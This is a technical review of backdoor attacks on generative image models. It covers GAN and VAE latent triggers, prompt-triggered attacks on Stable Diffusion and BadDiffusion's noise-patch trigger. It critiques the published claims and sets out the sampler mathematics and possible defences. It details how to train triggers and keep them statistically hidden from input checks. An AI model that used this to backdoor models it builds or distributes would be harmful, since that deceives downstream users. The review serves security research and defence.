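When codes have to come from outside, such as from a customer or another department, the company could add its own random numbers to each code and divide the sum by √2. A normally distributed code stays normally distributed, so picture quality shouldn't suffer, but a typical 100-number trigger moves by nearly 8, probably far enough to miss a narrow backdoor. The picture also changes, so this defence only suits uses where any good picture will do. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence for classifiers and warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

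If the supplier prescribes an unusual sampling distribution, such as Rawat and colleagues' example of a mixture of many normal distributions, the defender should ask why. Such a mixture can have legitimate uses, for instance when the training data fall into separate clusters, but the defender can still test codes from any gaps it leaves.

### Backdoored models in circulation

Salem and colleagues and Rawat and colleagues worked with models they had altered themselves, and neither group reports finding a backdoored GAN or VAE in real-world distribution. The altered StyleGAN and WaveGAN that Rawat and colleagues released are openly labelled as demonstrations. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about how common such models are, because a good backdoor doesn't show in ordinary use and someone would have to look for it.

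Attackers have uploaded harmful model files to public hubs, but the documented danger is malicious code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites the nullifAI incident on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which involved files in Python's pickle format. These files can run a program when someone opens them. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this attack but does not remove a backdoor contained in ordinary model weights.

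Hugging Face has also introduced signatures for model files, though few publishers use them so far. A signature lets a user confirm who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose a tampered copy of StyleGAN presented as Nvidia's, but not a backdoor that the publisher added before signing.

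## The claim that the attacks do not suit diffusion models

Some researchers dismiss the GAN and VAE attacks as unsuitable for diffusion models. Pan and colleagues make the broadest argument for this in their July 2024 preprint, which introduces a semantic-guided latent space backdoor attack (SG-LSBA) on Stable Diffusion.

They argue that because the earlier attacks alter individual latent codes or low-level patterns, they may not give coherent control. They say that Stable Diffusion's latents hold several levels of meaning, from edges and textures to whole objects and scenes, and that the user's text steers them.

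The case can be put more strongly than they put it. In a basic GAN, the image depends only on the latent code, but in Stable Diffusion the same initial noise gives a dog with one prompt and a church with another. An attacker who wants one noise array to produce a stop sign has to make it override every prompt, and a user who asked for a dog would notice the stop sign at once. A backdoor triggered by the prompt's meaning could return an image that still seems to fit the request.

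This is a good reason to expect difficulties, but it is an argument and not a measurement.

### The attacks it cites

Pan and colleagues describe one earlier backdoor attack on GANs and one on VAEs, but neither paper they cite plants a backdoor in a GAN or a VAE. For the GAN attack, they cite *Plug & Play Attacks*, which is about model inversion, or reconstructing features of a model's training data from the trained model. For the VAE attack, they cite *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the 2020 paper that introduced DDPM, the basic modern diffusion model.

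A later passage credits Pasquini with a method for putting backdoors into the latent space of a VAE-based model. The citation number there points to GANSpace, a paper on editing controls for GANs. Pasquini's name appears two entries later with the title *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, but that paper is by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues. They attacked VAEs that were already trained and did not insert backdoors.

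In 2019, Pasquini and colleagues presented an inference-time attack on GANs that they believed was the first of its type on generative models without an encoder. In their hypothetical example, a website lets visitors supply the input to a GAN, and an attacker submits one that makes the site display offensive pictures.

Several reference numbers around the Pasquini passage are too low by two, so a numbering error probably explains part of the confusion. It does not explain the GAN and VAE references, because the only backdoor paper within two entries of either is the "latent backdoors" paper by Yao and colleagues, which concerns classifiers.

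The works that match the descriptions are by Salem and colleagues, for GANs, and Rawat and colleagues, for both kinds of model. Neither is in the preprint's reference list, and the criticism fits them poorly. Their targets included a recognisable stop sign, handwritten digits and a range of clothing pictures from which the attacker could choose. Salem and colleagues did use a low-level pattern, a coloured square, on autoencoders, but as the trigger rather than the target.

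However, none of the attacked models took a text prompt, so the experiments can't show what happens when a secret code and a prompt call for different pictures.

The evidence that Stable Diffusion's latents have layered meaning, the other half of the contrast, is also weak. Pan and colleagues cite three studies of "the latent space in SD models", but all three have "GAN" in their titles. If anything, those studies suggest that GAN codes carry meaning too, just as the smile vector that Creswell and colleagues found suggests that VAE codes do.

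A semantically rich latent space might even help an attacker. In *BadRSSD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack diffusion models that learn general-purpose representations of images. They argue that the lack of constraints on this semantic space makes a stealthy backdoor possible.

### What SG-LSBA tested

The trigger in SG-LSBA is a phrase. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns a prompt into arrays of numbers that steer the denoiser, and the attack adds a small network F that alters this encoding. "Latent space" here therefore means the encoded text, not the noisy array or the code that the VAE decodes. Training lowers

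‖F(z) − z‖² + 10 × ‖E(M\*(p)) − f‖² + 5 × (average of ‖M\*(q) − M(q)‖²)

where p is the trigger phrase, z is its encoding, q stands for ordinary prompts, and M and M\* are the clean and altered models. E is an image-recognition network that extracts visual features, and f describes the features of the target. The term in z keeps the phrase's encoding close to the original. The term in f pulls triggered pictures towards the target, and the term in q keeps ordinary pictures unchanged.

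The last two terms serve the same purposes as the fidelity and stealth losses in ReD. The stealth term uses the same formula, with prompts in place of latent codes. So Pan and colleagues train their attack with an objective much like one that Rawat and colleagues had already used on GANs and a VAE.

They tested four versions, and measured success as the share of triggered pictures in which a classifier found the target feature.

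| Effect of the trigger | Trigger phrase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed picture | "A trigger" | 98.82% |
| A small fixed picture inside a normal one | "interesting thing" | 97.36% |
| A related picture in an unexpected style | "A fish" | 99.52% |
| A chosen style unrelated to the prompt | "A painting" | 99.90% |

Pan and colleagues call these four "baselines", but all of them are versions of SG-LSBA. The experiment includes no GAN or VAE method and no trigger in the initial noise. The high success rates are evidence that phrase triggers work, but the experiment does not test the claim about the older attacks.

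The results don't clearly show that semantic guidance helps, either. In a comparison of triggers to replace "a pixel art", the related phrase "a pixelated image" set off the backdoor 94.86% of the time, while "a painting", which Pan and colleagues class as unrelated, did so 99.81% of the time. The related phrase did produce pictures whose captions matched the trigger better, with a similarity score of 74% against 68%.

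"A painting" is also a strange choice for a secret trigger, since people often type it into image generators. Proposition 1 requires a trigger to have zero probability if its target lies outside the normal data, and the probability of such a common phrase is far from zero.

The training sets were small, with 72 pictures of a cartoon shark, 100 pieces of pixel art and 200 pictures of clothes. That alone is no reason to doubt the result, because *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports success rates above 90% from only ten samples. The evaluation is more of a problem, because Pan and colleagues say they drew 1,000 prompts from each dataset's test set, but they trained on all 72 pictures in the shark dataset.

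The attacker they describe also differs from the one they tested. They assume black-box access, in which the attacker can send prompts and see the resulting pictures but cannot see or change the weights, and they propose search methods that need no gradients. In the experiment, however, they update the weights of both the denoiser and the text encoder with Adam, a gradient-based training algorithm, and an attacker would need the model file to do that. The result therefore applies to a supplier who distributes an altered model, the threat that Rawat and colleagues studied, and not to an outsider who can only query a service.

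### Narrower versions of the claim

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) make a more limited claim in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, that earlier GAN backdoors "cannot be applied and compared in our context" because GANs have no diffusion process. Their attack, BadDiffusion, changes how a diffusion model learns to remove noise, so that a pattern added to the initial noise produces the target.

The claim is reasonable as a statement about training procedures. BAAAN, for instance, needs a discriminator, and a diffusion model normally has none. But this doesn't rule out using a secret starting point to trigger a backdoor in a diffusion model. Chou and colleagues put their trigger in the initial noise, which is the closest thing a diffusion model has to a GAN's latent code.

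Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about defences in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of safety research. They write that established methods for detecting and removing backdoors do not apply directly to diffusion models, because generation takes many steps, the latents have many dimensions and text steers the result. But they also list fine-tuning and added noise among the general methods that can weaken these backdoors. If a defence fails to carry over, that helps the attacker and gives no reason to think the attack would fail too.

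### Backdoors that a prompt triggers

Many attacks on text-to-image models put the trigger in the prompt, and they differ mainly in which part of the model they alter. *Rickrolling the Artist*, a 2022 paper by Struppek and colleagues, changes only the text encoder. When the trigger is present, the encoder returns the encoding of a different prompt, and the unmodified denoiser generates an image from that encoding. Chou and colleagues also set this attack aside because it does not change the diffusion model itself.

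EvilEdit, from 2024, changes the denoiser's cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture. Each layer multiplies the encoded text by two tables of weights. The results, called keys and values, determine which words affect which parts of the picture and what they contribute. EvilEdit edits the tables so that the trigger words have the effect of the target's words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes SemBD, a later attack on the same tables. Its trigger is a region of meaning instead of a fixed phrase, so many different prompts can set it off.

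*BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only a small part of the denoiser, in the blocks that enlarge the picture towards the end of each pass. This changes 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, compared with 123 million for *Rickrolling the Artist* and 859 million for an attack that retrains the whole denoiser. The triggers were an invisible character, a Greek letter and a specific phrase. On three models of the Stable Diffusion family, success rates ranged from 99.82% to 99.97%. The backdoor had little effect on ordinary pictures as measured by FID, which rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on one model and fell slightly on the other two.

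None of this shows that triggers in the latents fail. A text-to-image model has at least two inputs, the prompt and the initial noise, and a successful attack through one is not evidence about attacks through the other. A fair test would keep the model, target and training budget the same and change only whether the trigger is in the prompt or the noise.

Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer prompt triggers to noise triggers. Anyone can type a phrase or persuade someone else to type it, but many services generate the noise themselves and don't let users supply it. With a GAN that takes no labels or text, the attacker has to use the latent code because it is the only input. Prompt triggers may therefore be popular more because they are convenient than because of any weakness in noise triggers.

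Pan and Du worked on both SG-LSBA and the later BadBlocks (Wu et al.). BadBlocks lists triggers in the noise and in the prompt as established ways to attack diffusion models, and says its method should work with nearly any existing kind of trigger. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the latents are a poor place for a trigger.

Prompt triggers are text instead of random numbers, but they share a weakness with the older attacks. The backdoor also affects inputs other than the trigger, and the attacker has to limit this. *The Devil is in the GAN* explains why a target must also affect the outputs for codes near the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports something similar for poisoned text encoders, where the backdoor makes the encoder more sensitive around the target and distorts the encodings of prompts with related meanings, even when no trigger is present.

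### Three questions in one claim

"The attacks do not carry over" can mean three different things, and the papers that make the claim rarely say which.

- Does the idea carry over, of hiding a target behind secret starting numbers? Pan and colleagues' argument about meaning and text bears mostly on this question.
- Does the training method carry over? Chou and colleagues' remark is about this. The answer may differ from one method to another, since Rawat and colleagues describe ReD and ReX, unlike BAAAN, as independent of how the original model was trained. Even so, both compare finished pictures, and a diffusion model needs many passes to finish one.
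- Does the altered component carry over? Stable Diffusion's VAE decoder is the kind of network that Rawat and colleagues backdoored, but in normal use its codes come from the denoiser, so an attacker who controls only the initial noise or the prompt can't hand it a trigger code directly. The denoiser itself has no counterpart in a GAN.

A "no" to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, an attacker might plant a noise trigger in the denoiser using a training method that would make no sense for a GAN.

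## How a diffusion model uses its latents

The sampler, the procedure that uses a trained denoiser to make a picture, largely determines how much a diffusion model's larger latents, many steps and text prompts hinder an attacker.

### From picture to noise and back

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a real picture x₀ and add noise in T small steps:

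x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε

Here ε is a fresh array of standard normal numbers, and β_t sets how much noise step t adds. In their experiments T is 1,000 and β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Write α_t for 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of all the alphas up to step t. A shortcut then gives the noisy picture at any step directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

At the last step ᾱ is about 0.00004, so hardly any of the picture is left. For each training example, the program picks a step at random, makes x_t with the shortcut, and adjusts the denoiser ε_θ to reduce

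‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Each example therefore trains the denoiser at a single step. Ordinary training never runs the whole chain from noise to finished picture.

Generation starts from the initial noise x_T and works backwards. In ancestral sampling, each step is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where z is fresh noise and σ_t is its size. The last step leaves z out.

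Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained denoiser also works without the fresh noise. Their method, DDIM, first estimates the finished picture and then mixes that estimate with the estimated noise, in the proportions that suit the next step:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t, t)

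Nothing in these two lines is random, so the initial noise and the prompt, if there is one, determine the output. *Couple to Control* (2026) lists two other common kinds of sampler with this property, those that follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE) from noise to picture and those used in flow-matching models. With any of these samplers, but not with ancestral sampling, a diffusion model is a function from codes to pictures, as a GAN generator is.

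### What "latent" can refer to

Stable Diffusion applies the same equations to the VAE's compressed code instead of the picture. There are therefore at least five things that a paper might call its latents.

| Latent | Size | Where its values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | 3,072 numbers for a 32×32 colour picture; 16,384 in Stable Diffusion | A random draw, or whoever supplies the noise |
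| Intermediate arrays | The same as the initial noise, once per step | The previous array and the denoiser, plus fresh noise in ancestral sampling |
| VAE code | 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion | The last denoising step |
| Activations inside the denoiser | Varies by layer | The denoiser, which computes them again at every step |
| Text encoding | One list of numbers per word or word fragment | The text encoder, from the prompt |

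The Stable Diffusion figures are for 512×512-pixel images, whose compressed array measures 64×64 with four channels (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, *Gaussian Shading*, 2024). A user can normally supply only the initial noise and the prompt, so an attacker who wants to put a secret code anywhere else has to get it there through one of those two or alter the software around the model.

The initial noise contains many more numbers than the 100-number codes of the DCGANs that Rawat and colleagues attacked. Ancestral sampling also adds fresh noise during generation, so a 32×32 color picture made in 1,000 steps uses the initial array and 999 more, or about 3 million random numbers. An attacker who sets only the initial noise controls a thousandth of them.

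However, a larger latent makes a trigger easier to hide. Two random codes of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart, while two random arrays of 16,384 numbers are about 181 apart, so an ordinary user is even less likely to draw one near the trigger by accident.

A long trigger is also no harder to deliver than a short one if the attacker can predict the seed. *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) points out that the seed controls both the initial noise and the noise at later steps. An attacker who knows the seed therefore knows all 3 million numbers in advance, which makes ancestral sampling as predictable as DDIM.

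The number of steps increases computing time for both attacker and defender. Song and colleagues needed about 20 hours to generate 50,000 small images with ancestral sampling on a 2018 graphics card, but less than a minute with a GAN. At the slower rate, the million samples that Rawat and colleagues drew from each suspect generator would take about 17 days. DDIM can cut this to less than a day by using 50 steps.

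### A one-number example

A made-up case shows why the sampler matters so much. Suppose that each "picture" is a single number and that the real data follow a standard normal distribution. The best possible denoiser then has a simple formula:

ε_θ(x_t, t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) x_t

Putting this into the ancestral step gives

x_{t−1} = √α_t x_t + σ_t z

Each step shrinks the incoming value slightly and adds fresh noise to make up the difference. Over 1,000 steps with the betas that Ho and colleagues used, the initial value is multiplied by √ᾱ_T, which leaves about 0.6% of it. An initial value of 3 moves the average output by only 0.02, while the fresh noise spreads the outputs over a range about a hundred times as wide. Even −100, the extreme value that Salem and colleagues used as a GAN trigger, moves the average by only 0.64. Taking fewer, larger ancestral steps doesn't preserve more of the initial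 value, because the shrinking factors still have the same product.

With DDIM, each step instead multiplies the value by

√(ᾱ_{t−1} ᾱ_t) + √((1 − ᾱ_{t−1})(1 − ᾱ_t))

which is very close to 1. About 99.8% of the initial value survives 1,000 steps, and roughly 96% survives 50. The denoiser is identical in both cases. Only the sampler has changed.

Ho and colleagues saw the same loss of influence in a model that generates celebrity faces. They ran ancestral sampling, stopped partway, and continued several times from the same array with different fresh noise. The faces differed significantly when the runs shared only the initial noise, but had features such as hair colour, pose and expression in common when the runs also shared the first 250 steps.

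The agreement after 250 steps is higher than the one-number example would suggest, where only about 6% of the value at that point remains at the end. That example leaves out the tendency of neighbouring pixels in a real picture to vary together. If 1,000 pixels all share one value, the same arithmetic gives a correlation of 0.88 between their average after 250 steps and their average in the finished picture, but still only about 0.2 between the initial noise and the finished picture. Ancestral sampling therefore determines broad features early, but mostly through the fresh noise added along the way rather than the initial noise.

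These figures describe a clean denoiser. One altered by an attacker could respond strongly to a faint pattern and reinforce it at each step, but the attacker would have to train it to do so, and the pattern would have to survive the fresh noise.

### Why training one step is not enough

TrAIL, ReD and ReX compare the image a generator produces in a single pass with the target. An attacker could apply a similar loss to only the first step of a diffusion model, so that the denoiser gives a strange noise estimate whenever it receives the secret array.

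At that step, the estimate has very little weight. With 1,000 steps and the usual betas, changing every number in the estimate by 1 changes each number in the next array by about 0.01 in DDIM and 0.02 in ancestral sampling. The remaining 999 steps would therefore start from almost the same array as they otherwise would. The attacker's loss hasn't trained the model to do anything unusual with that array, so those steps would probably turn it into an ordinary picture.

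One solution is to treat the entire chain as the generator. *HOIDiNi* (2025), a system that generates human movement, does this with a clean model by backpropagating through every step of a deterministic sampler to find initial noise that gives the desired result. An attacker could backpropagate in the same way to change the weights instead of the noise, and the losses from ReD would then apply with little change. But each training example would need one denoiser pass per step, and because every step uses the same weights, a change that helps one step can disturb the others.

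The alternative is to train each step separately, on noisy arrays that lead from the trigger to the target. Attacks that add a pattern to the initial noise work this way. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) explains that the altered denoiser must maintain the trigger's shift at every step to reach the target.

The problem is smaller when the model takes fewer steps. Developers now often distil a slow diffusion model into a "student" that needs only a few steps, and a student with one deterministic step would have the same structure as a GAN generator. However, distillation can weaken the influence of the initial noise. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compares a 50-step video model with its 4-step student on the same eight starting noises. The student's videos were more alike for all four prompts shown, and on one prompt their diversity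 score was 0.247, compared with 0.607 for the 50-step model.

### What the initial noise controls in a clean model

The initial noise affects the picture even when the user supplies a prompt, which makes it a possible place for a trigger. Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion with deterministic samplers in *Guided Image Synthesis via Initial Image Editing in Diffusion Model*. When they kept the noise fixed and changed the prompt, for example from "a bus and a cat" to "a bus and a motorcycle", the bus usually appeared in the same place and looked much the same. Using new noise with the same prompt changed the layout.

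One proposed explanation for where an object appears in the image is that the denoiser's cross-attention layers add each word's features mainly to regions of the noisy array that already match the word. If the prompt includes "bus", some patches of the random noise will by chance resemble a bus slightly more than others. The first denoising steps strengthen that resemblance, so the bus appears there.

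The noise also influences the picture locally. When Mao and colleagues redrew the random numbers in one region of the noise, the corresponding region of the picture changed and the rest stayed almost the same. They used this to remove an unwanted third object from one picture and to correct a horse's legs in another. Each repair took four or five attempts on average.

They then moved blocks of noise instead of replacing them. For each word, they found the 4×4 blocks that matched it best and swapped them into the area where the user wanted the object. Over 6,000 captions from the MS COCO photo collection, the share of objects that appeared in the right place rose from 12.1% to 21.6%. For large objects it rose from 39% to 54%, while for small ones it stayed below 3%. Since the tendency to produce an object moved with the block, it must come mainly from the block's values rather than its position.

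Rearranging the random noise nearly doubled the success rate, which is a strong effect, but the method still failed almost four times in five. In a clean model, the noise influences where objects appear and what they look like, while the prompt largely determines what they are. An attacker who wants the model to produce a stop sign regardless of the prompt would need to change its weights.

Later work mostly supports this division. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share a pose, colours and composition. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) trained a classifier to identify which of 1,024 seeds had produced a picture, with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to give grey pictures, and others added borders or inserted text when the model was filling in a missing area. These quirks occur in clean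 models, so a defender who finds a seed with odd results hasn't necessarily found a backdoor.

The initial noise also affects how well a picture follows its prompt. Text-to-image systems usually apply guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's estimates with and without the prompt. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some initial noises produce pictures that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others produce pictures that drift away from it under strong guidance.

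Several methods exploit these differences by changing the noise before generation starts. In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) pushed the noise in a direction suggested by the prompt and rescaled it to its original length, which improved quality and agreement with the prompt. A defender who checked only the length of incoming noise would miss this kind of change. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) found that pink noise, in which broad patterns are stronger than fine ones, consistently gave more varied pictures. This fits the arithmetic above, in which broad patterns have the most influence on the result.

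*Golden RPG* (2026) builds on a small network that takes the prompt as input and corrects the random noise to suit it. Such a network could break a noise trigger by changing it before it reaches the denoiser. It could also give an attacker a new way to deliver a trigger, since a company that installs someone else's noise-correcting network gives that person control over the initial noise.

### Reading the noise back from the picture

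Watermarking gives the best measurements of how much initial noise survives generation. The owner of a model hides a mark in the noise, generates a picture as usual, and later tries to recover the mark from the picture alone by running DDIM backwards. Song and colleagues tested this reversal on small photographs by converting each one to noise and back. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000, which means a typical pixel was off by about 12% and 1% of the brightness range, respectively.

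*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts a pattern of rings into the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The paper scores detection by the area under a curve, where 1 means perfect separation of marked from unmarked pictures and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Stable Diffusion, the score was 1.000 for untouched pictures and averaged 0.975 across untouched pictures and those that had been blurred, cropped, rotated or otherwise altered. The watermark raised FID only from 25.3 to 25.9.

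The rotation result may not be reliable. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reimplemented the method and matched its performance on untouched pictures, but its version scored 0.463 on rotated ones, compared with 0.935 in the original. This matters little for a backdoor, because the trigger only has to work when the model turns noise into a picture.

Yang and colleagues recovered much more information. Their method hides a 256-bit message in the signs of the 16,384 numbers:

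1. Copy each bit 64 times, which gives one bit for every number in the noise.
2. Encrypt the result with a secret key, so that the bits look random.
3. Draw each number from the positive or negative half of the bell curve, depending on its bit.
4. Generate the picture with a deterministic sampler.

Reading the message involves encoding the picture with the VAE, running DDIM backwards with an empty prompt, decrypting the signs and taking a majority vote among the copies. This recovered 99.99% of the bits from untouched pictures and about 97% from damaged ones. With a 4,096-bit message and four copies of each bit, it recovered 94%. If the errors are independent, about 85% of the individual signs survived.

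The prompt did not erase this information. Accuracy on untouched pictures stayed above 99.9% at every guidance strength from 2 to 18, a wider range than people normally use. Yang and colleagues also describe a forgery in which an attacker recovers the noise from someone's harmless picture and uses it with a different prompt to make a harmful one. The watermark then identifies the innocent person as the source.

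The signs of thousands of values in the initial noise can still be read from the finished picture, even though the prompt has changed what the picture shows. This is good evidence that the initial noise still matters when text steers generation. But both watermarks depend on deterministic sampling. Wen and colleagues' watermark relies on DDIM, and Yang and colleagues' relies on samplers that follow an ODE.

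Yang and colleagues also prove that nobody without the key can efficiently tell the marked noise from an ordinary random draw, provided the cipher is secure. Trigger noise made in the same way would be just as hard to spot. Reusing a key would weaken this protection, because the same message would then give the same signs every time. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) presents a version that works with a fixed key.

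### Meaning inside the denoiser

Other researchers have looked for meaning in the denoiser's activations. Many denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink the array in stages and then enlarge it again. Ho and colleagues' model for small photographs shrinks the array from 32×32 to 4×4.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, studied the activations at the network's narrowest point, which they called h-space. They looked for a change to these activations that would alter one attribute of the image, for example by adding a smile. The same change worked on different faces and at different steps, a larger change had a stronger effect, and they could combine several changes. Creswell and colleagues' smile vector for VAEs behaved in much the same way.

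Kwon and colleagues found that the edit worked well only when they applied it to DDIM's estimate of the finished picture, and not to the noise that DDIM mixes back in. Each DDIM step computes both from the denoiser's noise estimate, and if an edit changes both, the two effects largely cancel out.

Haas and colleagues (2023) later found directions in h-space for pose, age and other attributes without training on labelled examples, which makes it less likely that Kwon and colleagues' training method produced the structure. But much of this evidence comes from models of faces, and newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, which have no comparable narrow point.

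H-space is mainly useful to a backdoor attacker as a set of activations to alter. Users never supply these activations, so a secret h-space code can't serve as a trigger the way a GAN's latent code can. An attacker with access to the weights could make the denoiser shift the activations towards a target when the noise or prompt contains a trigger.

### Whether diffusion latents are "richer"

Pan and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion's latents hold several levels of meaning. This description fits the denoiser's activations better than the initial noise. Researchers disagree about how much meaning the noise carries. Song and colleagues blended two initial noises, got sensible pictures in between, and compared this to the same effect in GANs. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) cites later work that found the noise could be used to reconstruct images accurately but had no high-level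 meaning and did not blend smoothly.

The two findings may partly reflect different standards, since a blend can look plausible at every point and still change identity or content abruptly. The seed experiments suggest that the noise carries layout, colour and pose more reliably than object identity.

Different levels of a GAN can also use its latents to control different features. StyleGAN feeds its intermediate latent vector into the network at resolutions from 4×4 up to 1,024×1,024. Karras, Laine and Aila, who designed it, found that changing the vector at the coarse levels alters pose and face shape, while changing it at the fine levels mostly alters colours and small details. Such rich latents do not by themselves protect a model from backdoors, since Rawat and colleagues took less than a day to make StyleGAN produce a stop sign from one particular latent code.

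A diffusion model's initial noise has a spatial layout, unlike the 100 numbers in a DCGAN code. A patch in the top left corner of the noise mainly affects the top left of the picture. This could make some backdoors easier, since an attacker could try to use a small patch of noise as the trigger and leave the rest random.

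## Experiments that plant noise triggers in diffusion models

BadDiffusion, a 2022 attack by Chou and colleagues, uses a small patch of the initial noise as the trigger. In one test, the patch is a grey box 14 pixels wide in a 32-by-32-pixel array. The attacker adds the box to otherwise random noise, and the altered model turns the result into a picture of a hat. Without the box, the model generates ordinary photographs. As in the GAN attacks, the attacker is a supplier who releases a trained model, and the user checks FID and similar scores before accepting it.

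### How every step learns the trigger

BadDiffusion applies the ordinary noising process, which ends at noise centred on zero, to most of the training images. For a chosen share of them, called the poison rate, it uses a second noising process, which starts at the target y and ends at noise centred on a different picture, r:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here r is a training image with the trigger stamped over part of it. At the start √ᾱ_t is close to 1, so x′_t is nearly the target. By the last step √ᾱ_t has fallen to about 0.006, and r has almost its full weight. A single step of the same process is

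x′_t = √α_t x′_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) r + √β_t ε

Subtracting r from both sides makes the change easier to see:

x′_t − r = √α_t (x′_{t−1} − r) + √β_t ε

This is the ordinary noising step with its origin moved from zero to r, so the array drifts towards r instead of zero.

To reverse the process, ancestral sampling needs an average previous array of

(1/√α_t) (x′_t − (1 − √α_t) r − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) ε)

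The user's sampler is the standard one. Its formula has no term for r, and it uses the denoiser's estimate ε_θ in place of ε. The two averages agree only if that estimate makes up the difference:

ε_θ = ε + (√(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t)) r

The fraction is very close to half of √(1 − ᾱ_t), so on the poisoned examples the attacker trains the denoiser to return the true noise plus up to about half of r. This target changes with the step, but each example still needs only one pass through the denoiser, as in ordinary training. At generation the trigger is added to noise alone, with no training image, so the denoiser also has to learn to ignore the rest of r.

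Chou and colleagues give two different weights for r, which could mislead anyone who reimplements the attack. They define the process with 1 − √ᾱ_t and use the same weight in the appendix derivation, but the notes under two later formulas give √(1 − ᾱ_t). Only the first is consistent with the loss they train on. The error matters because at step 100 of 1,000, the first weight is about 5% and the second is about 32%.

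### A cloud of noise instead of one code

In the simplest GAN attack, a single latent code triggers the backdoor, while in BadDiffusion any random noise array triggers it once the pattern g is added. The attacker can therefore use fresh noise each time, and a rounding error won't make the attack fail.

However, this cloud overlaps with the cloud of ordinary noise. Suppose both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. The best way to tell them apart is to assign each array to the nearer centre, which misclassifies an array with probability Φ(−D/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x. The error rate is 16% at D = 2 and about 3 in 10 million at D = 10.

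Shifting each number in an array of 3,072 by 0.18, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, is enough to produce a distance of 10. The shift would raise the array's typical length from 55.4 to 56.3. Since the length of random draws already varies by about 0.7, a check on length would usually miss the shift.

The overlap between the shifted and ordinary noise distributions rules out a perfect attack. Any set of arrays that has probability one under the shifted distribution also has probability one under the ordinary one, so a model that always produced the target from triggered noise would always produce it from ordinary noise too. The attacker has to accept that triggered noise will occasionally miss the target and ordinary noise will occasionally produce it, though at D = 10 both errors are too rare to notice.

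A cloud also holds up better if the defender adds random numbers to each input and divides by √2, as a company might with GAN codes. This would move the centre of the triggered noise from 10 to about 7.1. If the model produced the target whenever the input was past the midpoint of 5, and so nearer to the trigger's original centre than to zero, the backdoor would still work about 98% of the time.

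Predicting the seed no longer helps the attacker much, because an untampered random number generator will almost never produce the trigger pattern. Someone has to add it, for example through a picture that the user asks the model to repair. Chou and colleagues tested this with blurred images and images with missing lines or boxes. The backdoored model repaired the images unless they contained the trigger, in which case it returned the target.

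### Results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ

For CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues either took a clean model released by Google and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) or trained the same network from scratch for 400. They measured fidelity by the mean squared error over 10,000 triggered outputs. The table gives their results for the grey box and two targets, a hat and a box in the corner. On the same triggered noise, the clean model's error was 0.241 for the hat and 0.106 for the corner box. Its FID was 14.8.

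| Poison rate | Target | Error, fine-tuned | FID, fine-tuned | Error, from scratch | FID, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hat | 0.158 | 8.5 | 0.000003 | 18.0 |
| 5% | Corner box | 0.053 | 9.9 | 0.00005 | 18.1 |
| 20% | Hat | 0.00001 | 8.9 | 0.000002 | 19.5 |
| 20% | Corner box | 0.0001 | 12.9 | 0.00001 | 22.0 |

They conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings, but their fine-tuning results don't really support this. At 5%, the error for the hat is still about two-thirds of the clean model's, and a second table gives 0.074 for what seems to be the same experiment, so the outcome at this rate is unreliable. At 10%, the errors are all below 0.01, and at 20% the copies are almost exact. Training from scratch works at 5%, but it takes eight times as many epochs and gives worse ordinary pictures.

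Fine-tuning is quick at the higher rate. With 20% poisoning, the error for the hat was 0.084 after 10 epochs and 0.007 after 20.

The improvement in FID from 14.8 to about 9 probably comes from the extra training, not the backdoor. The right comparison would be a clean model with the same extra training. Chou and colleagues trained one, but they report its FID as about 28.59 and call that better than the original, although a lower FID is better. So it is hard to say how much the backdoor itself reduces image quality.

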